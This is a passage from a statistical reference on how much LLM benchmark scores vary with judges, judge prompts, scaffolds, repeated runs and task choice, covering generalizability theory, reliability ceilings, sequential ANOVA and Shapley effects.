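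Their remedy is to assign the judges in rotation, with each judge scoring 16 of the 80 questions. This cancels the judges' average offsets and requires the same number of scores as using one judge. For Qwen, it lowers the standard error from about 1.0 point to 0.2. A judge that is lenient on some questions and strict on others still adds noise, which is included in the residual.

Zhu and colleagues also tested how often each method ranked the wrong model first, taking the full panel's ranking as correct. With five judge calls per question, a single randomly chosen judge made this error 51% of the time, and the rotation made it 20% of the time. With 50 calls, the single judge was still wrong about half the time, while the rotation was wrong 0.2% of the time.

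The 94% figure applies to a single model's score. When one judge scores two models, its general leniency cancels in the difference, much as question difficulty does in a paired comparison. In the published MT-Bench averages, the score difference between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a variance of about 0.02 across judges, compared with 0.86 if a separately drawn judge scored each model. For Gemini and Qwen, the variance is about 1.3, so almost nothing cancels. Qwen as a judge gave both itself and Gemini 8.02, while Claude gave Qwen 5.99 and Gemini 8.68.

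### Twelve prompts for one judge

A judge can also label the same response differently when its instructions change. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) tested 12 prompts with one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which labelled six models' responses to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench.

Zhang wrote twelve judge prompts, all of which defined harm in the same way. The prompts differed in whether the judge had to assess each claim separately or give one overall verdict, and in whether they described the judge as an expert. Each of the four combinations had three versions.

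DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt, a difference of 24.2 percentage points. Rewording the prompt without changing its structure or use of a persona moved the rate by up to 20.1 points. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points across all 12 prompts.

This is compatible with Messing's finding that prompt wording contributed under 0.5% of the variance, because that figure is a main effect, averaged over three judges. If a new wording makes one judge stricter and another more lenient, the change counts as prompt × judge interaction. With only one judge, both effects change the score. In Messing's data, the interaction is about 1% of the variance of a label. At a 94% safe rate, the label variance is 0.94 × 0.06, or about 0.055, so rewording the prompt would shift one judge's score by a standard deviation of about 2.5 points.

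Zhang's 24.2 points, however, is the gap between the highest and lowest of 12 results for the most affected model. The harmful rate averaged over the six models ranged from 5.7% to 17.6%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Messing's score also pools several models, so 4.3 should be compared with Messing's 2.5, and the two are not far apart.

The prompts and test items can plausibly explain the rest. Messing used the original prompt and a language model's paraphrases of it, and considers the resulting estimate a lower bound. Zhang wrote more varied prompts, but the deliberate differences between them mattered little. In a breakdown of the published averages, structure accounts for about 12% of the variance between prompts, the expert persona for 3%, and the choice among Zhang's three versions for 76%.

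The third version gave the highest average harmful rate in all four combinations. Zhang suggests that its description of the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist" made the judge stricter. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the third version also gave the highest rate in the prompts without a persona.

Most of the variation came from copyright requests, for which the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points. No other category varied by more than 5.4. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they account for about 10 of the 12 points in the average over models. Zhang suggests that responses to these requests are open to interpretation, such as when a model paraphrases a protected text. A benchmark without copyright requests could look much less sensitive to the prompt.

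Zhang also ran a second experiment with three judges, but gave them different prompts. GLM-5 was more lenient than Claude Sonnet on the prompts they shared. GLM-5 used only the third version of each prompt and labelled 14.2% of responses harmful, whereas Claude Sonnet had labelled about 17% harmful with those same prompts. Claude Sonnet's rate in the second experiment was 7.9%, however, which makes GLM-5 look stricter. A crossed design, in which every judge uses every prompt, would have avoided this confusion.

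### Whether judges are a sample or a fixed choice

Messing treats items and prompts as random because the benchmark could have used others like them. Judges are fixed because researchers choose them deliberately and usually have too few to estimate how judges vary in general. Yet the formula divides the judge component by the number of judges, as one would for a random sample. An earlier version of the paper omitted that component from its projection, in which doubling the items lowered the variance by 38.7%. With the component included, the published shares imply a reduction of about 22%.

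Which calculation is right depends on what the score should mean. If a benchmark officially defines its score as the average verdict of three named judges, their offsets are part of the definition and add no error. Zhu and colleagues take this approach with their panel of five. If the panel has T judges and M of them score the answers, the judge term is

(J/M) × (T − M)/(T − 1)

The second factor is 1 when one of five judges is used, one half when three are used, and zero when all five are used. If Messing's three judges were treated as the complete panel, this factor would remove the 43.8%.

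If the score should instead reflect language-model judges in general, 43.8% is probably too low. Messing divides the sum of the three judges' squared deviations by three, but estimating the variance of a larger population requires dividing by two, which raises the share to about 54%. Even that estimate is very rough, because it rests on only three judges. The true share could be anywhere from about 24% to 98%, based on the interval for three levels given earlier and with the other components held at their estimates.

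The judges are not a random sample from any particular population, either. Messing compared three panels of three judges on 24 of the AILuminate items. The item × judge interaction made up 60.6% of the variance of a label for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, 28.3% for three open models, and 23.8% for the original three judges. Messing concludes that differences in capability don't explain the disagreement. The exact shares are less certain, because the original three judges' share was 44% on the full 141 items.

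### Agreement between judges is not accuracy

These studies measure how much results differ between judges and prompts, but not which results are correct. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, point out that many responses have no objective label for harm. Using responses from 13 models, they applied the scoring methods of five safety benchmarks to every benchmark's set of requests.

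The unsafe rate had a median standard deviation of 15.5 points when the scoring method changed and 9.9 points when the requests changed. Changing the scoring method had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own scoring method labelled 97% of responses to its requests unsafe, while the JailbreakBench method labelled about 12% of the same responses unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions method counts almost any answer as unsafe, whereas the JailbreakBench method requires specific harmful details. Three of the other methods used the same judge model, GPT-4o-mini, but their rates still ranged from about 29% to 45%, so instructions and thresholds affect the results even when the judge stays the same.

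Agreement is still useful evidence when people can check some of the labels. In another of Messing's experiments, nine people and three language models classified 50 responses about state institutions. The language models' labels always matched the human majority on the third of responses where those labels varied least between prompts, judges and temperatures, but only 54.6% of the time on the third where they varied most. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised overall accuracy from 76.3% to 80.2%.

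Averaging across judges cannot remove a bias they share, and a variance decomposition does not detect it. In a pilot where judges compared two responses, they chose the second about 81% of the time. Adding more judges with the same bias would have made the result more precise but not more accurate. Messing found the bias by checking how often each position won, and reduced the second position's share to 66% by balancing the order of the responses and correcting for position.

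## Tasks, models and scaffolds on agent leaderboards

Scaffolds cause much the same problem for agent leaderboards as judges do for safety benchmarks, because an evaluation uses only a few of them and each one affects every task. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the open model Devstral-2 on SWE-bench Verified with two scaffolds. It resolved 63.5% of the issues with nano-agent, the researchers' own minimal scaffold, and 34.9% with R2E-Gym. DeepSWE, a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for coding, resolved 31.4% with nano-agent and 34.4% with R2E-Gym. Devstral-2 therefore led DeepSWE by 32 percentage points with nano-agent and by half a point with R2E-Gym.

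Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied how far such differences undermine the rankings on a whole leaderboard. They analysed 29,923 runs from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), covering 54 models, 13 scaffolds and 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks. The tasks include fixing software, browsing websites, reproducing the results of scientific papers and helping airline customers. Each run is one attempt at one task and either succeeds or fails. A model with two reasoning-effort settings counts as two models. They also analysed the smaller Harbor Index, which has nine models, four scaffolds and 82 tasks.

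### What the score is meant to measure

Hardy and colleagues use generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963. Messing's design studies also draw on it. The theory uses variance components, but researchers must first decide what the scores should distinguish. Kishore calls this the object of measurement. In the tutorial on language tests, it is the learner's response. On an agent leaderboard, it can be the model alone or the system, which is a model with its scaffold.

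A difference between the things being ranked is signal if it would persist under other, equally acceptable conditions. Any other variation that can change the ranking is noise. A company choosing a coding agent to deploy should rank combinations of model and scaffold. For that company, Devstral-2's unusually good results with nano-agent are signal, because it can deploy the two together. A researcher who wants to know which model is better across scaffolds should treat the same model-by-scaffold interaction as noise.

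Bjarnason and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B, which makes six systems in all. If these three models and two scaffolds were the only ones in existence, the published averages would attribute 65% of the variance in one run's score to the models, 4% to the scaffolds, 30% to their interaction and 1% to repeated runs. A ranking of systems can count 99% of this variance as signal, and a ranking of models only 65%. (The 4% for scaffolds is harmless in a ranking of models that all use the same scaffold, because it moves all of them equally.)

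### A ceiling that more tasks cannot raise

Suppose every model attempts the same t tasks with the same s scaffolds. Write M for the variance component of models, MS for the model-by-scaffold interaction, TM for the task-by-model interaction and E for the residual. The reliability of a ranking of models is then

reliability = M / (M + MS/s + TM/t + E/(st))

This is the signal's fraction of the variance that affects comparisons. It also equals the squared correlation between the observed scores and the scores the models would get if one averaged over all such tasks and scaffolds. For systems, the scaffold component S and the interaction MS count as signal, while the task-by-scaffold interaction TS is an additional source of noise:

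reliability = (M + S + MS) / (M + S + MS + (TM + TS + E)/t)

For example, suppose M is 4, S is 3, MS is 2, TM and TS are 10 each, and E is 30. With 50 tasks and one scaffold, the runs rank systems well, with a reliability of 9/(9 + 1) = 0.90, but rank models rather poorly, with a reliability of 4/(4 + 2 + 0.2 + 0.6) = 0.59.

As the number of tasks grows, the terms divided by t vanish, but MS/s stays the same. The reliability for models therefore approaches a ceiling of

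M / (M + MS/s)

which is 4/6 = 0.67 here. Running the same 50 tasks with a second scaffold raises the reliability to 4/(4 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.3) = 0.73. This is higher than any number of tasks could achieve with one scaffold, and it takes only twice as many runs.

The formula applies to rankings. If the score itself matters, as when a developer has promised to act once a model passes some threshold, an easy set of tasks or a generous scaffold is also a source of error. With a task component of 50, the reliability of the models' scores in the example would be only 0.36. Hardy and colleagues found that the reliability of the scores themselves stayed near zero for several of the nine benchmarks, even as more tasks made the rankings more reliable.

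### System rankings and model rankings

The first three columns of numbers are from Hardy and colleagues. The last one follows from the ceiling formula.

| Benchmark | Systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks | Models, unlimited tasks and a second scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.94 |
| SciCode | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.91 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.81 |
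| τ-bench Airline | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.80 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.71 |
| USACO | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.55 |
| GAIA | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| AssistantBench | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.35 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.27 |

Across the benchmarks, reliability ranges from 0.935 to 0.994 for systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. Unlimited tasks would raise the reliability for models by at most 0.097, on τ-bench Airline, and by less than 0.01 on four of the benchmarks. Online-Mind2Web already has 300 tasks, so a shortage of tasks explains little of its low reliability for models.

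Hardy and colleagues describe these ceilings as the limit under the observed scaffold coverage, which is two or three scaffolds per benchmark. But their published variance shares reproduce the ceilings only if s is 1, so the ceilings describe a leaderboard with a single scaffold. This makes the case for a second scaffold clearer, because on SWE-bench Verified Mini, unlimited tasks would raise the reliability by 0.009, while a second scaffold could bring it to about 0.7.

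### Pooling benchmarks

A model can also be good at one benchmark and mediocre at the others. For a claim about agentic ability in general, this model-by-benchmark interaction (BM) is noise too, and so is the three-way interaction with scaffolds (BMS). With N tasks in total spread evenly over b benchmarks, the reliability becomes

M / (M + BM/b + MS/s + BMS/(bs) + (TM + E/s)/N)

Spreading the same N tasks over more benchmarks reduces the two benchmark terms and leaves the others unchanged. Hardy and colleagues project that, with the same number of tasks, reliability rises from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with all nine.

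The published estimates are roughly 0.61 for M, 0.27 for BM, 0.13 for MS and 0.30 for BMS. With one scaffold and many tasks, the formula gives a reliability of 0.61/1.31 = 0.47 for one benchmark and 0.61/0.80 = 0.76 for nine, close to the published projections. Even with unlimited benchmarks, using a single scaffold would limit reliability to about 0.82.

The 0.841 for CORE-Bench Hard is for ranking models on CORE-Bench tasks, so ability specific to that benchmark counts as signal. The 0.44 is for ranking models on agentic tasks of many kinds, so the two figures are consistent.

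Pooling can also save money. The full set of HAL runs cost more than $47,000. Running about 14 tasks from each benchmark is projected to cost $8,144 and still give a reliability of about 0.71. The Harbor Index showed the same general pattern, although few of its benchmarks have enough tasks for this analysis.

Hardy and colleagues checked their estimated model effects against rankings on four other agent benchmarks. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.79 for the model effects and 0.46 for a simple average of HAL scores. The model effects matched the rankings more closely on all four benchmarks, but three of the comparisons involved only six or seven models, and none of the four differences was statistically clear on its own.

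### Shares on the log-odds scale

Hardy and colleagues estimated how much each source contributes to the variance of a single attempt. They used several statistical models, three of which appear here:

| Source | Logistic | Bayesian logistic | Linear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task, within a benchmark | 32.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| Benchmark | 25.9% | 29.9% | 7.5% |
| Residual | 23.6% | 16.8% | 45.6% |
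| Task × scaffold | 5.2% | 5.5% | 7.0% |
| Model | 3.3% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Benchmark × scaffold | 2.6% | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| Scaffold | 2.0% | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| Benchmark × model | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Benchmark × model × scaffold | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Model × scaffold | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Task × model | 0.4% | 4.0% | 4.7% |

The linear model is fitted directly to the outcomes, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. The logistic models add up the effects in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. Each attempt can be thought of as this sum plus a random term, with the agent succeeding if the total is above zero. The Bayesian version, which Hardy and colleagues use for their reliability figures, also starts from a weak assumption about the size of each component.

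A logistic model sets its scale by fixing the residual variance at π²/3, or about 3.29, rather than estimating it from the data. The residual's 23.6% share therefore means only that the variances of the other components add up to about 3.2 times that fixed amount, not that 23.6% of the variation in success rates is unexplained.

Equal differences in log-odds also do not mean equal differences in accuracy. An increase of one unit raises a success rate of 50% to 73%, but a rate of 2% only to about 5%. Large differences in log-odds between nearly impossible tasks therefore hardly affect a model's score. On SciCode, where no model solved more than 10% of the tasks, the choice of task accounts for 77% of the variance in the logistic model and 24% in the linear model of the same data.

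The reliability of model rankings is much less sensitive to the scale, because it depends only on the ratios between the components that involve the model. With one scaffold and many tasks, reliability in the three columns is 0.43, 0.45 and 0.46 for one benchmark, and 0.72, 0.74 and 0.73 for nine. The case for pooling benchmarks is therefore better supported than any individual variance share.

### What a sparse table can support

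Of the 13 scaffolds, 11 appear on only one benchmark, so the data cannot show whether their good results come from the scaffold in general or from its fit with that benchmark. Only the other two, HAL's generalist scaffold and browser-use, help to separate these effects. Scaffold and benchmark are therefore not independent sources of variance, although the variance formulas assume that they are.

The model-by-scaffold interaction determines the ceilings, and measuring it requires models that have run with more than one scaffold. By the published counts, 13 of the 21 models on GAIA had done so, but only 2 of 24 on SWE-bench Verified Mini and 1 of 13 on USACO. With so little overlap, the estimate depends on the statistical method. For USACO, under the linear model, differences between models account for 6.2% of the variance and the interaction for none, which would make the reliability of model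 rankings about 0.98. Under the ordinary logistic model, differences between models account for none and the interaction for 10.3%, which would make the reliability zero. The published value of 0.375 is between these two and probably reflects the Bayesian model's prior assumptions more than evidence about USACO.

The uncertainty is large even with more overlap. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well the model rankings from two scaffolds would agree on the same tasks. This inter-scaffold reliability was 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) and 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard (95% interval 0.631 to 0.947). The data clearly support a difference between these two benchmarks, but not an exact ordering of all nine.

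The pooled result also depends heavily on CORE-Bench Hard, which separates the models best. When Hardy and colleagues removed it, the projected signal fell to less than twice the noise, which corresponds to a reliability below two thirds. Removing any single model changed the variance shares little.

The high reliability of system rankings is more robust. Differences between scaffolds count as signal in this reliability, but two scaffolds are too few to estimate the size of those differences. For AssistantBench, scaffolds account for 18% of the variance in the Bayesian model and none in the ordinary logistic model. The ordinary model's components still give a reliability of about 0.82 for systems, compared with the published 0.935.

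Even a more complete table can give an unreliable model ranking if it is small. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied generalizability theory to five models, each with scores for four scaffolds and four safety benchmarks. The reliability of the model ranking was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. The interaction between models and benchmarks made up 59% of the variance. With eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks, the projected reliability was only 0.51.

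### Run-to-run variance

HAL rarely includes two runs of the same system on the same task, so its residual combines run-to-run randomness with the three-way interaction between task, model and scaffold. Bjarnason and colleagues did repeat runs, making ten attempts at each of the 500 issues for every combination of model, scaffold and temperature, 60,000 in total. The standard deviation of the overall score between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points.

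From these figures, we can estimate that run-to-run randomness accounts for roughly half of the variance of a single attempt, and the choice of issue for the other half. If attempts at different issues are independent, the average variance between attempts at the same issue is 500 times the variance of the overall score. Averaged over the twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, this is about 0.094, compared with a total variance of 0.192. Ten runs are too few for a precise figure for any single combination.

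*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) split the variance in the same way for two other benchmarks. Differences between questions accounted for 30–77% of the variance on GAIA, depending on the model, and 50–71% on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. The agents' inconsistency accounted for the remaining 23–70%.

In HAL's linear model, the residual is about 55% of the variance for one system on one benchmark. If run-to-run randomness is about half of the variance there too, it makes up most of the residual, and the three-way interaction is fairly small. This comparison is rough because the two studies use different benchmarks and models.

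Small differences grow quickly over a long run. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs on the same issue typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. Runs of DeepSWE with nano-agent diverged at a median of the 5th token (a word or part of a word) at temperature 1, and the 56th at temperature 0. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning. It then searched one file in the first run and a whole directory in the second, and only the second run fixed the bug.

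At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a true two-point difference between agents takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. This calculation leaves out the data variance.

Methods that automatically improve an agent by rewriting its prompts, memory or scaffold add another source of randomness, because each run produces a different agent. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan et al., 2026) ran seven of these methods 1,030 times in total and evaluated each resulting agent repeatedly. Scores from repeated evaluations of the same agent had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 3.7 points on three benchmarks and up to 4.5 on Terminal-Bench. Across runs of the same method, the agents' average scores had a standard deviation of 0 to 12.3 points, depending on the method, model and benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, comparing one run of each of four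 methods identified the best method 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

*MedicalHarness* (2026) tests every model with every scaffold on medical tasks and runs each pair more than once, so it can divide the variation in benchmark scores among the model, the scaffold, their interaction and repeated runs.

### Four scaffolds on τ-bench

τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, comes with four scaffolds of its own. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models with each of them on the same 15 retail tasks, once per task:

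| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool-calling | 73% | 67% | 67% |
| Few-shot | 73% | 53% | 60% |
| Act | 67% | 60% | 67% |
| ReAct | 53% | 47% | 40% |

Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 27 points, a difference of four tasks. GPT-4o tied for first place when run with the act scaffold and came last when run with ReAct. The choice of scaffold accounted for 2.9% of the variance in the result of a single attempt, and the model for 0.8%. Zhang and colleagues rely only on which share is larger, because each cell contains so few attempts.

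ReAct was the worst scaffold for all three models, which is fairly convincing evidence that the choice of scaffold affects average scores. The evidence that it changes the ranking of models is weaker. When Zhang and colleagues reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same tool-calling scaffold, its score rose from 73% to 87% because two of the 15 tasks went from failure to success. That suggests noise with a standard deviation of very roughly 7 points in the score for each pair of model and scaffold. After subtracting the average effects of the models and scaffolds, the remaining differences have a standard deviation of about 5 points. Noise alone could explain them, so the experiment gives no clear evidence of the interaction between model and scaffold that limits model rankings.

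Some differences between scaffolds can also come from leaked answers. According to Zhang and colleagues, HAL's developers found that the few-shot scaffold for τ-bench's airline tasks loads examples that overlap with the test set. The developers excluded that scaffold from their own analysis, but Hardy and colleagues included it, so leakage may account for part of the scaffold variance they found on τ-bench Airline.

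## What independence means and what happens without it

Papers that divide up the variance of a score often describe its sources as independent or not independent. They use the word for three different claims:

- Independent draws: knowing the configuration of one source does not help to predict the configuration of another.
- Additive effects: changing one source moves the score by the same amount whatever the configuration of the others.
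- Uncorrelated runs: knowing the error of one run does not help to predict the error of another.

Any one of these can fail while the other two hold. Suppose the initialisation moves a score up or down by 2 points and the data order moves it up or down by 1, with even odds each time:

| What fails | Set-up | Variance of one run | Variance of the average of ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Every run draws both sources afresh and separately | 5 | 0.5 |
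| Independent draws | One seed always pairs the better initialisation with the better order | 9 | 0.9 |
| Additive effects | The two sources also interact, by 1 point up or down | 6 | 0.6 |
| Uncorrelated runs | All ten runs use the same initialisation | 5 | 4.1 |

When the draws are dependent, the total variance also includes twice the covariance of the two effects. Here the covariance is 2, so the total is 4 + 1 + 2 × 2 = 9. If the seed paired the better initialisation with the worse order, the covariance would be −2 and the total would be 4 + 1 − 4 = 1.

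If initialisation contributes a variance of 4, data order 1 and their interaction 1, the total variance is 6. Varying one source at a time gives an average variance of 5 for initialisation and 2 for data order. These sum to 7 because both include the interaction.

Averaging runs that share an initialisation cannot remove the variance it causes, and the same was true of the shared hyperparameters in the study by Bouthillier and colleagues. With ten runs, the variance from initialisation stays at 4 while the variance from data order falls from 1 to 1/10, so the average has a variance of 4 + 1/10 = 4.1. The correlation between any two runs is 4/5.

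### When "not independent" means interaction

Bouthillier and colleagues gave each source its own seed, yet they describe the sources' contributions to the variance as "not independent" because the contributions do not add up to the total. Pecher and colleagues write "interactions (dependence)", as if the two words were synonyms. Dufour and colleagues called their three training seeds "not independent" when the seeds' fractions of the variance summed to more than one.

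Seeds that a researcher draws separately are independent by construction, whatever the scores look like. If the variances from each source then don't add up to the total variance, the cause must be interaction between the sources, unusual values for the settings held fixed, or too few runs.

Dependence comes from how configurations are assigned, so a researcher can check for it before seeing any scores and may be able to remove it by assigning them differently. Drawing seeds more carefully does not remove interaction, because interaction comes from how the pipeline responds to the configurations. Measuring it requires a crossed design.

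Messing assumes that the random effects are independent with a mean of zero, that no interaction involves more than two sources, and that the prompt versions are interchangeable, with the same rubric, answer format and scoring. The model has a separate term for each two-way interaction, so the variances of all the terms sum to the total variance even when the effects of judges and prompts interact.

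### Where real dependence comes from

If a program uses one seed for both initialisation and data order, the two are completely dependent, so grouping the runs by either one explains exactly the same variance. Pecher and colleagues point out that a single global seed can control all the algorithmic sources that are not under study. This is harmless because nobody is trying to divide the variance among those sources.

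Dependence also arises when an earlier choice limits a later one. For example, a text can appear in a prompt only if the researcher has first selected it for the labelled pool. Some combinations of choices are therefore impossible, and Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, call these "holes". In their simplest case, two sources have two configurations each, but only three of the four combinations can occur. The number and order of examples in a prompt have this structure if the prompt contains either one or two examples, since two examples can go in either order but a single example has only one. Methods that hold one source fixed and vary the other fail here, because they cannot vary the order when the prompt has one example.

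This kind of dependence remains even with separate seeds and appears as interaction between them. That is probably why Flan-T5's results on film reviews show a large three-way interaction.

On agent leaderboards, dependence comes from how developers choose which scaffolds to run with which models. Hardy and colleagues assume that model and scaffold effects are independent, which would be wrong if developers tended to give the strongest models the best scaffolds. They also warn that when no shared model or scaffold connects parts of a table, their Bayesian priors can still produce estimates for those parts but cannot supply evidence about them.

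### How the order of entry changes the credit

Suppose two models have ten runs between them, and the stronger model mostly ran with the better scaffold:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 45 (four runs) | 55 (one run) |
| Model B | 65 (one run) | 75 (four runs) |

Model B scores 20 points more than model A with either scaffold, and scaffold Y adds 10 points to either model, so the effects are additive. The total variance over the ten runs is 185.

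A sequential ANOVA enters the sources one at a time and assigns each the variance it explains beyond what the earlier sources explained. If the model enters first, the model averages are 47 for A and 73 for B, which have a variance of 169. The scaffold then explains the remaining 16. If the scaffold enters first, the scaffold averages are 49 and 71, which have a variance of 121, and the model explains the remaining 64.

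| | Model's share | Scaffold's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model enters first | 91% | 9% |
| Scaffold enters first | 35% | 65% |

Both calculations are correct, but they rank the two sources differently. Either source can explain 105 of the total variance of 185, and each calculation assigns that part to the source it enters first. Adding runs in the same proportions would not change the results. With equal numbers of runs in the four cells, the total variance would be 125 and the model's share would be 80% in either order.

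A factor does not always explain more variance when it enters first. If the run counts were swapped, so that the cells with four runs had one and the cells with one run had four, the weaker model would mostly use the better scaffold. The two effects would then partly cancel, and the total variance would be only 65. The choice of model would explain 49 of it if it entered first and 64 if it entered last.

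In *ReasonBENCH*, Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) divided up the variance of reasoning scores by entering its possible sources in a fixed order. They tested ten reasoning strategies on one language model, and twelve language models with one strategy, running each 30 times on six tasks. They entered the tasks and the systems (strategies or models) first, then the interaction between them, the individual questions, the interaction of systems with questions, and the repeated runs. They entered the number of tokens last, so that differences between tasks or systems would not be attributed to it. The number of tokens explained 5.7% of the variance in the comparison of strategies and 0.8% in the comparison of models.

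Token use explains 5.7% of the variance after accounting for strategy. Strategies that search through many lines of reasoning use more tokens, so token use would probably have explained more of the variance, and strategy less, if the analysis had entered token use first. The order of the other terms should matter little, because every system attempted every question equally often.

### Redefining and grouping the sources

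Often the best remedy is to define sources that can be drawn independently. In the pipeline of Pecher and colleagues, label selection and example choice could become a single source: which texts are in the prompt. The data split is harder to redefine because it also determines the test examples. One could treat the test set and the training pool as separate sources. They would be slightly dependent, since no text can be in both, but this hardly matters in a large dataset.

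Redefining the sources also changes what a researcher can learn from the study. If a share of the variance is attributed to "which texts are in the prompt", the researcher cannot tell whether it comes from which 1,000 samples were labelled or from which of those samples were chosen as examples. The distinction could matter to someone planning a project, because labelling costs money and choosing examples costs almost nothing.

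Grouping keeps the original sources but gives dependent ones a joint share of the variance. For example, initialisation and data order become "the training seed", and a model with its scaffold becomes a system. The usual formulas then apply if the groups are independent of one another. In the table of two models and two scaffolds, the systems explain 100% of the variance, but this does not show how much comes from the scaffold.

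If only a few cells are missing, a researcher can fill them or drop the rows that contain them. *Safety Under Scaffolding* excluded Gemini 3 Pro because the model had no usable result on one benchmark. This made the table complete but left only five models to rank.

### Following the order in which choices are made

When one choice comes before another, a nested model can divide the variance in that order. The first choice's part is the variance between the average results for each of its options. Each later choice's part is the variance it adds once the earlier choices are fixed, averaged over those earlier choices. By the law of total variance, these parts always sum to the total, even if the options at one stage depend on the stage before.

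Suppose a prompt contains either one or two examples. The one-example prompt scores 70, and the two-example prompt scores 78 with the examples in one order and 86 in the other. If the three possible prompts are equally likely, the total variance is 42.7. The number of examples explains 32 of this (75%), and their order explains the remaining 10.7 (25%).

Entering example order first reverses the percentages, because the single-example prompt then has to count as "order 1". We have good reason to reject that result, since the pipeline chooses an order only after it has picked two examples. The model and scaffold on a leaderboard have no such natural sequence, so a nested statistical model does not help there.

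*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (Lu, Zhu and Li, 2026) applies a nested model to scoring, decoding and training. It proves that if each level adds independent error with a mean of zero, the variances add up, so each further level can only increase the total. The result also holds without independence, as long as the error at each level averages zero whatever happened at the earlier levels.

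Lu and colleagues' test across benchmarks used data points that were not independent, and the result missed its preregistered threshold after the strictest removal of duplicates. They call this a failure of the theorem's independence assumption. It looks more like correlated measurements, which can occur even when the levels themselves are independent.

### Shapley effects

Shapley effects average over all possible orders of entry, so there is no need to choose one. In each order, a source contributes the variance it explains beyond the sources before it. Its Shapley effect is the average of these contributions, divided by the total variance.

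The method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley used it in 1953 to divide a team's output among its members. Owen applied it to variance with independent inputs in 2014, and *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Song, Nelson and Staum, 2016) extended the analysis to dependent inputs.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule under which the credits sum to the total, sources that always contribute equally get equal credit, a source that never contributes gets none, and a source's credit in the sum of two problems is the sum of its credits in each.

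In the first table of this reference, with two initialisations and two data orders, the total variance was 5. Initialisation explains 1 if it enters first and 5 if it enters last, and data order explains 0 or 4:

| | Enters first | Enters last | Average | Shapley effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initialisation | 1 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Data order | 0 | 4 | 2 | 40% |

Owen and Prieur show that, for independent sources, the Shapley effect splits the variance of each interaction equally among the sources in it. Initialisation gets its own variance of 1 plus half of the interaction's 4, and data order gets the other half. In a three-way interaction, each source gets a third. A Shapley effect therefore always lies between the main share and the total share when the sources are independent.

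For the unbalanced table of models and scaffolds, the Shapley effects are 63% for the model and 37% for the scaffold. These are close to the 60% and 40% above, even though the initialisation and data order were independent and interacted strongly, while the model and scaffold were dependent and did not interact. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) lists as a limitation that Shapley effects cannot distinguish pure interaction from dependence.

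When sources are dependent, a source can also get credit even if it has no effect on the score. If the scaffold in the unbalanced table had no effect, its Shapley effect would still be 18%, because knowing the scaffold helps to predict the model. If one seed sets both initialisation and data order, initialisation and data order each get 50% regardless of their real effects. Owen and Prieur consider this even split reasonable because the score is a function of either source alone, but it doesn't help someone decide which of the two to control.

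They prefer Shapley effects to a version of ANOVA for dependent inputs, because that version cannot handle combinations of inputs that never occur and can give negative importance. It calculates each source's importance as its own variance plus its covariance with the others. In the case where the weaker model mostly used the better scaffold, the scaffold would get 25 − 30 = −5, or −8% of the total variance of 65. A scaffold that adds ten points would therefore rank below one with no effect, which would get zero. The scaffold's Shapley effect in the same case is 13%.

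An exact calculation needs the variance explained by every non-empty subset of the sources, which is 1,023 subsets for ten sources. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) estimates all the effects from random orderings of the sources, using (d + 1)N runs for d sources and N repetitions. When sources are dependent, it has to draw the settings of some sources conditional on the settings of others. Drawing prompt examples from a given pool is easy, but the method also has to draw a random pool that contains given examples. Broto and colleagues avoid this by using nearest neighbours in an existing sample. Even so, if a model has run with only one scaffold, the data contain no direct evidence of how it would have performed with another.

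### Is an even split of interactions arbitrary?

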